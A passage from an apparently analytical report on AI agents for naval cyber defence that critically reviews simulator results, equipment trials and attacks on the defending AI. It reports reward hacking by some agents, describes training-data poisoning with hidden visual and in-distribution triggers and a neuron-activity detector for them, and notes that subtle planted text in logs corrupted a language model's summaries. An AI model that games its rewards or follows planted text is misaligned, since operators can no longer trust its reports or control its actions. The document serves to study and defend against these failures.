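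Each pair of agents probably trained at the alert rate at which it was scored. Wilson and colleagues don't say so outright, but they plot a learning curve for each rate and remark that no pair with imperfect alerts found the best strategy "within the training time set". If so, the pair that received 75 per cent of alerts had practised for a million steps with that handicap, and the experiment measures the effect of missing information rather than of an unexpected change. Agents that trained with every alert and then lost a quarter of them to battle damage might do much worse, but Wilson and colleagues report no figure for them.

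### False alarms, delays and failed actions

In the original experiment, alerts could go missing but were never false. In *Applying Action Masking and Curriculum Learning Techniques to Improve Data Efficiency*, Wilson, Holmes and colleagues (2024) added false alarms and delays and set up three levels of difficulty.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a false alert, per node and step | 0% | 1% | 3% |
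| Chance that an infected node raises an alert, per step | 100% | 90% | 75% |
| Delay of alerts for attack stages 1–4, in steps | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Delay of alerts for attack stages 5–8, in steps | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Chance that a defensive action works | 100% | 90% | 75% |

Alerts for the last four stages always arrive immediately. Alerts for early stages have the longest delays because these stages look more like ordinary use of the system, and a detector needs more evidence before it reports them.

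The follow-up used one defending agent instead of two, and its episodes end in defeat only when every critical node has fallen. Its scores therefore can't be set beside the earlier ones. For comparison it included a simple hand-written defender, which the researchers designed with a cyber security expert. At each step this program goes down a list of priorities:

1. Contain a node that has an alert and connects to a critical node.
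2. Recover a critical node that is offline.
3. Contain any other node with an alert.
4. Eradicate the infection on a node that has an alert and connects to a critical node.
5. Eradicate the infection on any other node with an alert.
6. Recover a contained node.
7. Wait.

The table gives the mean reward per episode for this program and for four ways of training an agent. A perfect defender would score close to 1.

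| Defender | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 0.988 | 0.883 | −1.895 |
| PPO alone | 0.977 | 0.104 | −2.791 |
| PPO with action masking | 0.977 | 0.816 | −0.743 |
| PPO with curriculum learning | – | – | −0.569 |
| PPO with both | – | – | 0.137 |

Plain reinforcement learning did worse than seven lines of rules at every level. The hard level changes all the conditions at once, so the scores can't be used to tell which of them hurt performance. In the earlier experiment, losing a quarter of the alerts barely affected the performance of two agents, so the collapse here probably comes mainly from the false alarms, delays and failed actions, or from how they combine, although a lone agent also has only half as many moves as two. A run that changed only the delay would help to settle this, and would bear directly on the argument about speed.

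Even the hard level understates the problem of false alarms. Suppose the network has twenty nodes that can raise alerts and one of them is infected. Each step then produces an average of 0.75 genuine alerts and 0.57 false ones, so about 57 per cent of alerts are genuine. In the invented example of the frigate's detector, only 8 per cent were. The share is higher in the simulation mainly because every episode in IPMSRL contains an attack, whereas a ship spends most of its time without one. With no attack, the same twenty nodes would raise about thirty false alerts in 50 steps. The follow-up doesn't measure how much healthy equipment its agents would then shut down, which a captain would need to know first.

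### Training from easy to hard, and barring actions

Curriculum learning starts an agent on an easy version of the task and makes the task harder as the agent improves. Wilson and colleagues moved their agent from easy to medium after 850,000 steps and to hard after 1.7 million. Its score at the hard level rose from −2.791 to −0.569.

Action masking stops the agent from choosing actions that make no sense at that moment. Before each choice, the program cuts the probability of those actions to almost zero. There were five masks:

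- no containing or eradicating on a node without an alert
- no containing a node that is already contained
- no eradicating or recovering on a node that isn't contained
- no new action on a node while another is in progress there
- no recovering a critical node that is already running

With these masks, the agent reached a score of −0.743 in under a million steps instead of 2.5 million. Masks and curriculum together gave 0.137, the only positive score at the hard level.

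These gains are large, but they rest on four training runs per method, and each agent was tested in the same simulator it trained in. The best score is also far below the 0.98 that agents reach at the easy level. The follow-up does not report a win rate for the best-scoring agent, so it is unclear how often that agent would have kept the ship's propulsion running.

The scores also don't show that learned behaviour beats rules. An expert helped to write the masks, so the best agent combined rules and learning. The hand-written defender couldn't judge whether an alert was false, and it chose at random among active alerts of equal priority. Wilson and colleagues argue that better rules for this would be very hard and slow to write. That may be true of excellent rules, but the follow-up doesn't try even a simple one that would take minutes to add, such as waiting for a second alert before containing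 anything far from a critical node.

The first mask prevents the agent from acting on an infection that raises no alert. This matters little in the simulator, where an infected node has a 75 per cent chance of raising an alert at every step and so rarely stays silent for long. At sea, an intruder who had learned to evade the detector could stay silent for a whole patrol, and the agent would be unable to act on the infected console even if an engineer suspected it.

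Masks are still probably the most useful result for a cautious navy, because they firmly limit what a program can do even when nobody can read its reasoning. Engineers could, for instance, bar the agent from containing the chilled-water controller while the ship is in action. Wilson and colleagues suggest such safety limits as future work. They also warn that an agent trained with masks needs the same masks in service, so the crew couldn't switch one off in an emergency and expect the agent to behave sensibly.

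### Networks and attacks the agent has not seen

In their conference presentation *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence*, Miles and Farmer report that agents performed poorly in scenarios and against attackers they had not met in training. This is usually called overfitting, which means the agent has learned the peculiarities of its training cases instead of the general task. It matters for ships because their networks change during refits and after missile hits.

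One ARCD project tried to fix this by training agents on a variety of networks. It used the language model GPT-4 to generate 80 simulated military networks, trained agents on 60 of them and tested them on the other 20. The agents contained a graph neural network, which processes a network as a set of linked objects and so can accept a new layout without a redesign. Agents that trained on more networks did better on unseen ones. Testing on unseen networks makes this a fairer test than those in IPMSRL, but the same language model produced both sets, so the unseen networks probably resembled the training networks much more than a damaged frigate would resemble an intact one.

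According to Frazer-Nash, BMT and ADSP also ran eight experiments in the IPMS simulator itself on techniques meant to carry knowledge from one task to another. Self-predictive representations performed better than PPO on unseen tasks. Networks with a built-in memory or an attention mechanism performed poorly when the scenario changed suddenly. The techniques also often needed more data than PPO to retrain on the new task, which is a serious drawback for a ship on patrol.

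A ship may not be able to retrain its agent at all. Miles (2024), in *AI vs. AI*, points out that connectivity, safety and security constraints will restrict updates to agents on deployed platforms. Miles also notes that military adversaries are more likely to have the resources for novel attacks.

An agent that can't handle every change to a network would be more useful if it could recognise when one occurs. The company Advai built an agent that tracks its uncertainty about the network and recommends actions to a person. Frazer-Nash reports that in a 35-node simulation with up to 118 attacks per episode, the agent earned 22 times the average reward of a PPO agent. That ratio means little because the zero point of a reward scale is arbitrary. Frazer-Nash gives no figure for whether the agent's uncertainty rises when the network changes, which would be more useful to know.

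### Agents that score well for the wrong reasons

Training raises whatever the reward function measures, which can differ from what the designers wanted. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent collects reward without doing the job. Miles and Farmer report that one ARCD agent outscored a rule-based defender "but gamed the scenario", though they don't say how. In another project, a tool that Decision Lab and Actica Consulting built for checking agents exposed some whose average reward kept rising although they weren't learning to complete their task. A milder case occurred in IPMSRL. Agents whose reward depended only on the state of the network won almost every episode but took about ten steps, because that reward gave them no incentive to finish quickly. Agents with a fuller reward took 3.2 steps.

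More detailed rewards do not always help. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, compared several rewards in two simulators of ordinary computer networks. They noticed that most such simulators score the network only at the end of each step, so the score misses any machine that an attacker takes over and the defender cleans within the same step. Bates and colleagues instead counted the largest number of compromised machines at any point in the step. They trained 25 agents for each set-up and tested each on 1,000 episodes.

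One simple reward added a point when no machine was compromised and subtracted a point when all of them were. Another reward was dense, with penalties for every compromised machine and for actions with significant drawbacks. The table shows the average number of compromised machines in the first simulator, across networks of 2 to 50 machines. Lower is better.

| Order of moves | Simple reward | Dense reward |
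|---|---|---|
| Attacker first | 0.90 | 5.65 |
| Defender first | 0.61 | 3.99 |
| Random | 4.50 | 13.24 |

When the attacker moves first, 0.90 is the best possible score, because the attacker strikes in nine steps out of ten and always gets in. Agents trained with the simple reward do clearly better in every row. But both kinds of agent do far worse when they can't predict who will move next, and real attackers don't take turns. In the 50-machine network with random order, agents trained with the simple reward left 18 machines compromised on average, while the best of the 25 left 0.94. The same training method produced both excellent and poor defenders, so a navy would have to test the particular agent it planned to install.

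The results from the second simulator, which has 13 machines on three connected networks, are less clear. The best simple reward did only slightly better on average, with 1.29 compromised machines against 1.41 for the standard dense reward. In the worst 5 per cent of cases it did worse, with 3.11 against 2.02. Attackers also disrupted the main operational server more often, 0.28 times per episode against 0.03. Bates and colleagues still prefer the simple reward, because attackers gained privileged access less often and mostly on users' own machines. A chief engineer might well disagree if the operational server were the controller of the chilled-water plant, because keeping it running would matter more than losing a few more consoles. Choosing a reward requires the same judgement about how harmful each outcome would be as setting the threshold for isolating a controller, but designers make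 it during training, long before anyone knows what the ship will be doing.

This affects how far to trust the IPMSRL scores, since that simulator also uses a detailed reward and moves in steps. A simple reward might not fix the problem, because an IPMSRL episode begins with an infection. Bates and colleagues think simple rewards work partly because the episodes in their experiments begin with a clean or nearly clean network.

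### Language models as defenders

ADSP also had GPT-4 defend the simulated ship, giving it a description of the situation in ordinary language and no training for the task. Frazer-Nash reports that the model won 90 per cent of episodes in the IPMS simulator and 100 per cent in PrimAITE, a simulator of office-type networks. The newsletter does not give the number of episodes or the difficulty settings. A 90 per cent win rate would be well below what trained agents achieve at IPMSRL's easiest settings, but remarkable at the hard level.

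GPT-4 is several generations old, and current models would probably win more often. A navy using them also wouldn't have to design a reward. But ADSP found that the model's success in altered environments depended on how relevant its existing knowledge was, and a warship's control system is unlikely to be described much in public text. ADSP also used a version of the model hosted in Microsoft's cloud, which a frigate under emission control couldn't reach.

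Another company, Tulpa, gave a group of language models separate roles, such as detecting attacks, predicting the next one, criticising plans and representing ordinary users. Their average score in a network simulation was −125.4, compared with −273 for a leading reinforcement-learning agent. But their reasoning often led to unpredictable or inappropriate actions, and they sometimes invented actions. Frazer-Nash concludes that this limits their use as autonomous defenders where the risks are high. An average can hide this kind of failure, since a model that handles most intrusions well could still score better overall even if it occasionally shuts down the propulsion for no reason. The best teams had five or six models, which would also need a lot of computing power on board.

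### Differences between the simulator and a ship

Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, draw on a workshop of 25 specialists from universities, industry and government. They argue that the main obstacle is now building a training environment that resembles a real network and gives the agent a realistic task, rather than improving the learning algorithms. Several of their warnings apply to IPMSRL.

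The IPMSRL simulation gives agents "magic" observations, meaning information that no real monitoring tool could supply. An agent learns the true state of a node by acting on it, and every genuine alert correctly identifies the stage of the attack. On a frigate, the same alert might show only that a controller had restarted twice.

Hicks and colleagues also want simulated users, because without them an agent can learn to defend a network by disrupting everyone on it. The IPMSRL papers describe no simulated crew, so although the agent loses some points for containing a console, the penalty doesn't depend on whether someone is using that console to fight a fire.

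The simulation also measures time in steps, whereas real defensive actions last for seconds or minutes and overlap with each other and with the attack. Wilson and colleagues don't specify how many seconds a step lasts, so a win in 3.26 steps is no evidence that the agent would be faster than a crew. The simulated machinery is much simpler than a ship's. A recovered node goes straight back to work, while a real chilled-water plant may need someone to check the pumps first.

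The attacker in IPMSRL follows fixed probabilities and doesn't change its plan in response to the defenders. Hicks and colleagues warn that agents trained against such attackers tend to be brittle. BMT has since built more realistic attackers by extending records of real attacks on industrial equipment, including Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges. These attackers cover a wider range of known methods, but the records can't include a method that an enemy has kept for wartime. Training against attackers that adapt is a separate line of research.

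The developers are open about much of this. BMT's own description, *IPMSRL*, presents the simulator as a tool for early prototypes, though it also includes an endorsement from Dstl's programme calling the simulator a "game-changer". Wilson and colleagues write that the simulator needs further work before it can represent a real system, and their results fit this more modest description better than the endorsement.

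Some of the missing measurements can be made without a ship. In *Rising cyber threats and workforce gaps*, the British defence company QinetiQ describes its independent evaluation of ARCD agents on a simulated military communication network. The evaluators measured how much each agent helped the network's users complete their missions, rather than how much reward it earned, and checked whether it did any harm when there was no attack. The best agent was then transferred to a more realistic environment, where the evaluators found that differences in configuration had affected the results and that more varied training could make agents more robust. QinetiQ gives no scores. Hicks and colleagues describe the transfer as a partial success that took a great deal of engineering. BMT and ADSP have been attempting a similar transfer with Dstl, from IPMSRL to a test system that imitates a Royal Navy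 ship's controls.

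## Trials on real and representative equipment

An agent in IPMSRL, the simulator in which BMT's agents trained, receives a list of nodes and alerts and chooses one of four actions. A ship's real controls produce network packets, log entries and sensor readings, and they respond only to exact commands in their makers' formats. Before a trained agent can defend real equipment, engineers have to write software that translates this data into the agent's inputs and the agent's actions into commands. The agent can fail because of a mistake in the translation, or because the equipment does something the simulator left out.

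### From simulator to equipment

The agent may see much less on a real network than it did in training. In CybORG, a simulator of an office-type network, the defending agent by default sees every move the attacker makes. In *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense*, Oesch, Austria and colleagues (2024) instead used detection odds they considered realistic, such as 50 per cent for a new user account, 15 per cent for a new process and 5 per cent for a new session. The agents' performance depended on these odds, and an agent trained with the wrong ones may fail on a real network. A navy would have trouble estimating the right odds for a warship, since it presumably has few recorded attacks on ships' machinery. Even at its hard level, IPMSRL gives the agent better odds of detection than Oesch and colleagues did.

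Actions can also go wrong in more ways on real equipment than in a simulator. Miles and Farmer report that IPMSRL agents still learned successful policies when only half of their actions worked. But a failed action in the simulator seems only to waste time, whereas a failed attempt to reload a real controller could leave it unable to start. Even simple repairs can be hard to automate. In one ARCD project, the company QTSL tried to use software to find and fix flaws that engineers had planted on virtual machines. According to Frazer-Nash, the scanner missed several of the flaws, and the project ran out of time before the repairs were complete.

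Real networks can also have hundreds or thousands of nodes, while the largest that ARCD's trained agents had successfully defended by August 2024 had about twenty. Most neural networks need inputs and outputs of a fixed size, as Oesch and colleagues explain, so adding a few consoles to a ship could mean retraining its agent from scratch. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (Dudman and Bull, 2025) describes the same weakness in many existing agents and proposes extensions to overcome it. In simulation, however, agents trained on nine nodes with a method called adaptive social learning won 88.4 per cent of episodes on a network of fifty, though Miles and Farmer call this result only indicative.

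Training agents on the ship itself would avoid the gap between simulator and equipment, but it isn't practical. Agents need thousands or even millions of practice rounds, each starting from a known state, and nobody can reset a frigate's controls that often.

Real networks are untidy, which may sometimes favour learned agents. In an early ARCD experiment, someone had accidentally misconfigured the simulated network. The learned agent adapted to the error, while rules written with an experienced cyber specialist did not account for it. Ships' networks have configuration errors too, especially after a refit.

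### The replica of a Royal Navy system

ARCD's stated aspiration was "Full Auto" cyber defence, meaning military platforms that defend and repair themselves. The programme spent more than £20 million before it ended in March 2025, including just under £10 million on 33 projects about how agents decide what to do.

The main naval result was the deployment of agents from BMT and its partner ADSP on a replica of a Royal Navy platform management system. The replica belongs to Dstl, which funded ARCD. The project also considered a ship-security laboratory at the University of Plymouth, but chose Dstl's system because it was closer to military equipment and focused on industrial controls. The project aimed to reach level 6 on the nine-level technology readiness scale, which usually means demonstrating a prototype in a realistic environment.

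Dstl wrote middleware, a layer of software between the agents and the replica. It presumably turns the replica's data into the kind of alerts the agents were trained on and turns their decisions into commands. This is a sensible way to make the transfer easier, but the middleware can introduce errors of its own. If it mislabels a healthy controller as infected because the controller is restarting, even a perfectly trained agent will isolate it. A navy would therefore have to test the agent and the middleware together, and probably again for each class of ship.

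Frazer-Nash reports that the team "successfully deployed" its first trained agents on the replica. Its published accounts omit how many attacks the agents faced, how many they stopped, how long they took, and how often they shut down healthy equipment. The accounts also don't compare the agents with fixed rules or a human crew. The work was classified and took place largely at Dstl's site at Porton Down, which may explain why these details are missing. The result shows that agents from a simulator can be connected to realistic naval controls, but it doesn't provide an error rate that a captain could use.

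The contractors themselves made the "world first" claim. Frazer-Nash's newsletter qualified it with "what we believe to be", but its *Realising the potential of autonomous cyber defence* (2025) dropped the qualification and announced "a world-first demonstration" in a representative military control system. Other countries may well have done similar work in secret, so the qualified claim is easier to defend.

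### An army vehicle in Norway

Norway's defence research institute, FFI, has published much more about a trial on land. In *Exploring reinforcement learning for incident response in autonomous military vehicles*, Madsen, Grov and colleagues (2024) put an agent on a Milrem THeMIS, an uncrewed tracked vehicle that Ukraine has used to evacuate casualties. The vehicle had to reach a certain point in a given time while an attacker, who had gained access through tampering in the supply chain, interfered with it from inside. The imagined frigate was compromised in a similar way, by malware that came aboard through a contractor.

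In the simpler version of the task, the attacker could switch the brake, the generator or the high-voltage system on or off. The agent could turn components on or off, or do nothing. A harder version added the vehicle's heading, noise and trajectory, along with actions to correct them. Madsen and colleagues trained one agent with Q-learning, which keeps a table of how good each action is in each state, and another with a deep Q-network, which replaces the table with a neural network. They trained both in a simple simulator, where 1,000 episodes took the deep Q-network about 23 minutes. The vehicle's own simulator runs in real time, so 1,000 episodes there would have taken 17 to 33 hours.

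The route in the simple simulator needed at least 800 steps, and the agent failed if it took more than 1,800. With a 10 per cent chance of attack, the neural network averaged 1,587 steps in the simpler version and 1,742 in the harder one. Averages this close to the limit suggest that some missions ran out of steps, although Madsen and colleagues describe both agents as successful and give no success rate.

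The trial on the real vehicle lasted two days, the first mainly for debugging. On the second day the vehicle moved jerkily, setting off quickly, stopping abruptly when an attack came, and starting again when the agent responded. The tracks also took a moment to react to commands, so the vehicle stood idle in a way it hadn't in simulation. Madsen and colleagues count the trial as a success because an agent from a simple simulator controlled a real military vehicle. They didn't measure whether the vehicle completed its mission in the trial.

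The trial left out most of what makes cyber defence hard. Madsen and colleagues assumed that something else would detect each attack, so the agent faced no false alarms. The attacks were crude, and a rule that always returned each component to its proper setting might have done as well as the agent. The baseline was an agent that acted at random, which was much easier to beat than such a rule. The agent also had no way to remove the attacker, who could switch the same component off again.

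The jerky driving would be a more serious problem at sea. Many large machines don't cope well with rapid stopping and starting, and an agent that kept restarting a ship's chilled-water plant could damage it, even if each restart was the right response to the latest attack.

### First aid for a robot and a drone

ARCD's "cyber first aid" agent, built by the company Exalens, is closer to what a frigate without cyber specialists would need. It contains an attack until experts can deal with it, either by acting on its own or by recommending an action to a non-expert. Miles and Farmer describe a trial on a physical test network of sensors, servers, laptops and a small wheeled robot. The agent worked from alerts about a real attack, so the trial covered every step from detection to response.

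When the attacker set up a hidden control channel, the agent dismissed one alert and then blocked the connection from the attacking machine to its target. When that machine began scanning the network, the agent blocked it more broadly because it had already behaved maliciously. The agent also blocked an attempt to guess passwords. Miles and Farmer judged these responses comparable to a human defender's. They also describe the agent's response as "machine-speed", but don't say how long it took.

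This is good evidence that software can respond to an attack on real equipment without waiting for a person, but it covers only one attack on one small test network. Blocking a connection is also one of the quickest repairs. On the frigate, the malware would already be inside the controller, and someone would have to reload the controller and restart the plant.

How narrowly the agent acts may matter more than how fast it acts. In the earlier invented example, whether to act on an alarm depended on how much harm isolating a healthy controller would do. Blocking one connection by mistake usually does less harm than isolating the whole controller, so the agent could reasonably act on weaker evidence. However, the blocked connection might be the one an engineer needs to run the plant.

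Exalens and Frazer-Nash then put the agent on a Dstl drone. Frazer-Nash reports "successful integration" in the first field trials but gives no figures, and says more testing was planned for January 2025. The agent was also the first ARCD agent with rules of engagement that adjusted which actions it chose.

A separate American project has the same name. *Cyber First Aid*, from the US military's research agency DARPA, describes software that finds a flaw, writes a small patch and installs it in the memory of a running system in about 16 seconds. Patching without a reboot would suit a ship's controllers, but DARPA calls the software an early proof of concept.

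### What evidence to ask for before use

QinetiQ developed a six-phase method for Dstl to test defensive agents on military platforms. The public description of the method doesn't name the phases. Evaluators test an agent, refine it and test it again, and they keep an updated list of the main risks and how large each one seems. The method requires evidence that the agent is safe and fit for its purpose.

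QinetiQ used this method in its evaluation of ARCD agents on the simulated communication network. Each type of network user had four mission objectives, and the evaluators measured how far the users met them in several situations:

- with no attack and no defensive agent
- during attacks
- after an attack, with the agent trying to restore the network
- with the agent running but no attack under way
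- in scenarios that differed from one another, to see how well the agent generalised

The fourth test matters most for a ship that is seldom under attack, because even an agent with an excellent record against attacks could be a bad purchase for it. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent raises mission success by 40 points out of 100 during an attack and lowers it by half a point the rest of the time. Unless the attacks it stopped would have done lasting damage, the agent would do more good than harm only if the ship was under attack more than about 1.2 per cent of the time.

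QinetiQ's more realistic test of its best agent used a virtual network running ordinary commercial software in the cloud, which was better than a simulator but involved no machinery. A US programme called CASTLE goes further in one respect, since according to Oesch and colleagues it requires companies to show that their agents work on part of an actual network. Success there wouldn't make the agent easy to retrain for another organisation's network.

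Physical trials are also too slow to establish that an agent is reliable. Suppose engineers attack the naval replica 20 times and the agent stops every attack. An agent that fails 14 per cent of the time would still have about a 5 per cent chance of doing that. Ruling out a failure rate above 1 per cent with the same confidence would take about 300 attacks with no failures, and the engineers would have to restore the replica after each one. Even then, the result would apply only to attacks like those they had tried. Unlike a simulator, trials on equipment can show that an alert leads to the right command and that the machine obeys it. But to learn how the agent would behave after a missile had cut the network in two, engineers would have to reproduce that damage.

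QinetiQ itself says that agents still need agreed standards for acceptance, better cooperation with human operators, and tools for fitting them into operational systems before they can enter service.

### The follow-on programme

In July 2025 Dstl gave Frazer-Nash a two-year contract for a successor called Autonomous Defensive Cyber. Despite its name, the programme concentrates on situational awareness for human users, or for people and AI working together in future. This means showing defenders what is on their network, which parts matter most and what an attacker may do next.

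Frazer-Nash's *New contract award to extend UK Defence Cyber research* (2025) gives only two reasons for the work, emerging user requirements and Britain's Strategic Defence Review. It doesn't say what the users asked for, or that autonomous response had disappointed anyone, and it promises to turn ARCD's ideas into "operational capability". It therefore gives little reason to see the work as a retreat, even though the earlier programme aspired to "Full Auto".

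The newsletter from the end of ARCD suggests a more ordinary explanation, which is that Dstl may simply have paid for the part that was closest to use. The programme's sensing tools were meant to inform autonomous agents, but human defenders found them useful straight away. Military units were already trying some of them or planning to, while BMT's agents had only just reached a laboratory replica.

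One of these tools, made by the company Riskaware, analyses network traffic to identify which devices are critical. On the frigate, a tool like this might indicate that the controller behaving oddly also supports the radar's cooling. If it were wrong, the engineers might waste time on the wrong controller, but the tool couldn't switch off the chilled water.

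## Experiments that attack the AI itself

The attackers in these simulations and trials targeted a network or a vehicle, but not the defending software. A real enemy could attack that software too. A conference poster from Frazer-Nash Consultancy (2024) acknowledges that adding defensive agents to a system gives attackers a new target, and Miles and Farmer list this among the open problems.

An agent's error rate understates the risk if an enemy can trigger its errors deliberately. Suppose, with invented figures, that the frigate's agent shuts down a healthy controller in one of every 100,000 situations and meets a new situation every minute. By chance, this would happen about once in ten weeks, probably when the ship is not under attack. An enemy who finds one of those situations and can recreate it can cause the shutdown at will, perhaps minutes before a missile attack. Ordinary testing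 is unlikely to reveal such a situation, because 300 trials would have only a 0.3 per cent chance of including one.

An enemy can alter the data or rewards during training so that the model learns a hidden fault. Once the model is in use, the enemy can alter or fake its inputs. If the agent is built on a language model, the enemy can also plant text for it to read. This text is also an input, but it needs separate treatment because a language model may follow it as an instruction.

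### Tests on an uncrewed boat

The closest maritime experiments, from the University of Plymouth, concern systems that recognise ships and obstacles rather than systems that defend networks. *A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems* (Walter, Barrett and Tam, 2023) sets out a procedure for red teaming, in which friendly testers play the enemy. The testers agree the limits of the test, gather information about the system, attack it and judge how likely each attack is, report the weaknesses, and test again after repairs.

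They applied it to Bauza, an experimental boat of the Royal Navy and the university. People normally steer Bauza from shore, but if the link drops, a model that recognises objects in camera images takes over. If the model detects nothing, the boat continues its mission. If it detects an object, the boat stops and waits for the link to return. The dangerous error is therefore missing a ship. For the riskier tests, the team put the same model on a much smaller boat and kept manual control of the throttle.

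In the most serious test, the team tampered with the stored training data so that the model misclassified a vessel whenever a certain visual marker was in view. The model behaved normally until the marker appeared, and then the boat ran into the vessel. Most of the antivirus software the team tried did not flag the tampering program as malicious.

Walter and colleagues don't report how many runs they made or how often the attack worked. The position of the sun affected the result, and salt or water on the camera weakened both the attack and normal recognition. They also built a detector for poisoned training images. It found 71 per cent of them, and 88 per cent of the images it flagged were poisoned. A developer could use it to pick out images for inspection, but it would miss nearly three in ten poisoned images.

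The team also altered camera images directly. In one example, the model's confidence that the image showed a boat fell from 0.82 to below 0.3, the minimum for reporting an object. Walter and colleagues consider this attack unlikely at sea, because the attacker would have to change the feed inside the boat carrying the camera, and anyone with that access would have simpler ways to take control. They are more worried about printed patches, which an attacker only has to place in the camera's view. But in their published example they added the patch digitally, and the vessel it hid was already hard to recognise in rain and poor light.

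An attacker may not need to attack the AI model itself. *Visualisation of cyber vulnerabilities in maritime human-autonomy teaming technology* (2025) combines tests on vessels, their remote control centres and their AI into a single case study, since a weakness in any of them could cause an accident.

### Checking one sensor against another

Two years later the Plymouth team tested a defence in *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness* (Walter, Barrett and Tam, 2025). They combined Bauza's camera and radar with AIS, the radio system through which ships broadcast their identity, position and size. A separate model finds contacts in each source. The system then checks whether the other sources show a matching contact and whether the positions and sizes agree. For example, a contact identified as an oil tanker fails the size check if its radar echo is that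 of a buoy.

Each check raises or lowers the model's original confidence, *C*₀, by a fixed amount:

final confidence = *C*₀ ± *δ*₁ ± *δ*₂ ± *δ*₃

The system keeps the result between 0 and 1 and shows it to the operator, who decides what to do about a suspicious contact.

The table converts the errors that Walter and colleagues report into average confidence. A good system assigns high confidence to real contacts and low confidence to false ones.

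| Test | Without the checks | With the checks | Best conventional defence tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real contacts, no attack | 0.62 | 0.75 | – |
| False contacts from altered images | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| False contacts from a patch | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| One false AIS or radar signal | 0.71 | 0.00 | – |
| Three false signals | 0.80 | 0.69 | – |
| Five false signals | 0.78 | 0.64 | – |

According to the paper's summary, loss (the average squared error) fell by "up to 100%" for false signals. The full reduction occurred with a single false signal. With three, loss fell by only 20 per cent, and with five by 29 per cent, which left the average confidence in ships that didn't exist far above the 0.3 reporting level. A likely reason is that several false signals can match each other, while a single one has nothing to match.

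Ordinary JPEG compression worked better against altered images than the sensor checks did. Walter and colleagues point out that compression can also erase small, distant objects, which may matter more at sea than the attack.

All the attacks in the 2025 tests created false contacts. None hid a real ship, which was the fault behind the 2023 collision. The checks might make hiding easier, because they lower confidence in a real ship when one sensor misses it. The test without an attack offers slight evidence of this. Its errors spanned a range of 0.77, which is possible only if at least one real contact ended with a confidence of 0.23 or less.

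The defence also depends on false radar signals being very hard to produce. That is a reasonable assumption for a research boat near Plymouth but less so for a warship facing an enemy with jamming equipment. A frigate under emission control has its radar off and would lose that check altogether. The team didn't test poisoned training data or an attacker who floods the system with contacts until it crashes. The checks nearly tripled the processing time, from 0.10 to 0.28 seconds, though the team had not yet optimised the program.

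### Whether more sensors help

Jatho and Kroll left open whether extra sensors help the defender or the deceiver. The answer depends partly on how the software combines the sensors' readings. As a hypothetical example, suppose an attacker has an independent 20 per cent chance of fooling each sensor.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Chance of forcing a false alarm | Chance of hiding a real attack |
|---|---|---|
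| One sensor | 20% | 20% |
| Three sensors, all must agree | 0.8% | 48.8% |
| Three sensors, any one is enough | 48.8% | 0.8% |
| Three sensors, two must agree | 10.4% | 10.4% |

If all three sensors must agree to raise an alarm, an attacker has to fool all of them to cause a false alarm but only one to hide. Requiring two out of three to agree helps against both attacks. But if the attacker has a 60 per cent chance of fooling each sensor, the two-out-of-three rule fails 65 per cent of the time, which is worse than using a single sensor.

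The sensors also have to be independent. Three monitors that send their readings through the same infected switch are little better than one. The vibration sensor on the frigate's pump would therefore need its own wiring.

A ship could require more sensors to agree for some actions than for others. One sensor might be enough to send an engineer to check the pump, while shutting the controller down might require all three. This would make a false shutdown hard to force without making a real attack easy to hide, provided an engineer is available.

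### From a camera to a network

The hidden fault is the part of the Plymouth work that applies most directly to cyber operations. If an outsider can tamper with a model's training, the model may pass its normal tests and fail only on a secret signal, whether it analyzes ships or network traffic.

The reassuring result about altered images does not carry over to software that defends a ship's network. At sea, the attacker had to break into the camera feed first. An intruder on the network already creates some of the traffic that the software examines, and sunlight and salt can't spoil the effect. But his traffic must still work as an attack after he disguises it. The Plymouth success rates therefore can't be used to predict how often such a disguise would work on a ship.

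Checks that compare sensors also need separate proof. A camera and a radar can observe the same ship, and their measurements of its size and position should agree. A network log and a pump's vibration are much less closely related. A worn bearing changes the vibration even when there is no intruder, and malware that only steals information may leave the pump running normally.

### Hidden triggers in learned agents

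The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, has studied hidden faults in the kind of agent that ARCD trained. The same programme funded the work. In *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) consider an insider who tampers with an agent's training environment and rewards. The customer who receives the finished agent does not know whether it contains a trigger or what the trigger looks like.

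Vyas and colleagues concentrate on triggers that resemble ordinary data but almost never occur naturally. *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers* (2021) had warned that these are easy to embed. Vyas and colleagues first tried an existing defence that cleans up what the agent sees. In the video game Breakout, it removed an obvious white square from the corner of the screen, but it failed against a missing tile that looked like a normal part of the game. It also took several days to run, longer than the agent's training.

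The next experiment compared a clean agent with a sabotaged one, both trained to cross a small grid while avoiding lava. The sabotaged agent walked into the lava when some of it formed a particular shape. Without that trigger, both agents succeeded in about 95 per cent of 1,000 episodes, so an ordinary acceptance test would not have distinguished them.

The trigger did leave traces inside the agent. Vyas and colleagues recorded the activity of 64 of its artificial neurons over 10,000 normal episodes to establish their usual range, then flagged any episode in which too many went outside it. The best version of this detector caught 92 per cent of the episodes with a trigger and raised a false alarm in 3 per cent of the others.

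This result is promising, but it comes from a very simple game. The team compared nine versions of the detector at up to 80 settings each. Most versions did well, but a navy with no example of the trigger wouldn't know which combination was best. As with the frigate's intrusion detector, false alarms would far outnumber real ones if triggers were rare. If one episode in 10,000 contained a trigger, there would be more than 300 false alarms for every real one.

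Vyas and colleagues suggest handing control to a person when the detector goes off. That could protect the frigate's chilled water, but an enemy who learned to set off the detector could take the agent out of action during an attack. The method also requires access to the agent's internal workings, so a navy would have to secure that access in its contract with the supplier.

### Text planted for language models

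Security logs include text that an intruder chose, such as account and file names, so a language model that reads the logs also reads words written by the enemy.

*Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) tested this on GPT-4o mini, a small and now well outdated model, using 200 logs for each condition. The model had to classify log entries, summarise them or recommend repairs. Blunt orders to ignore its instructions did not work, but subtler text did, and summaries were much easier to corrupt than classifications or recommended repairs.

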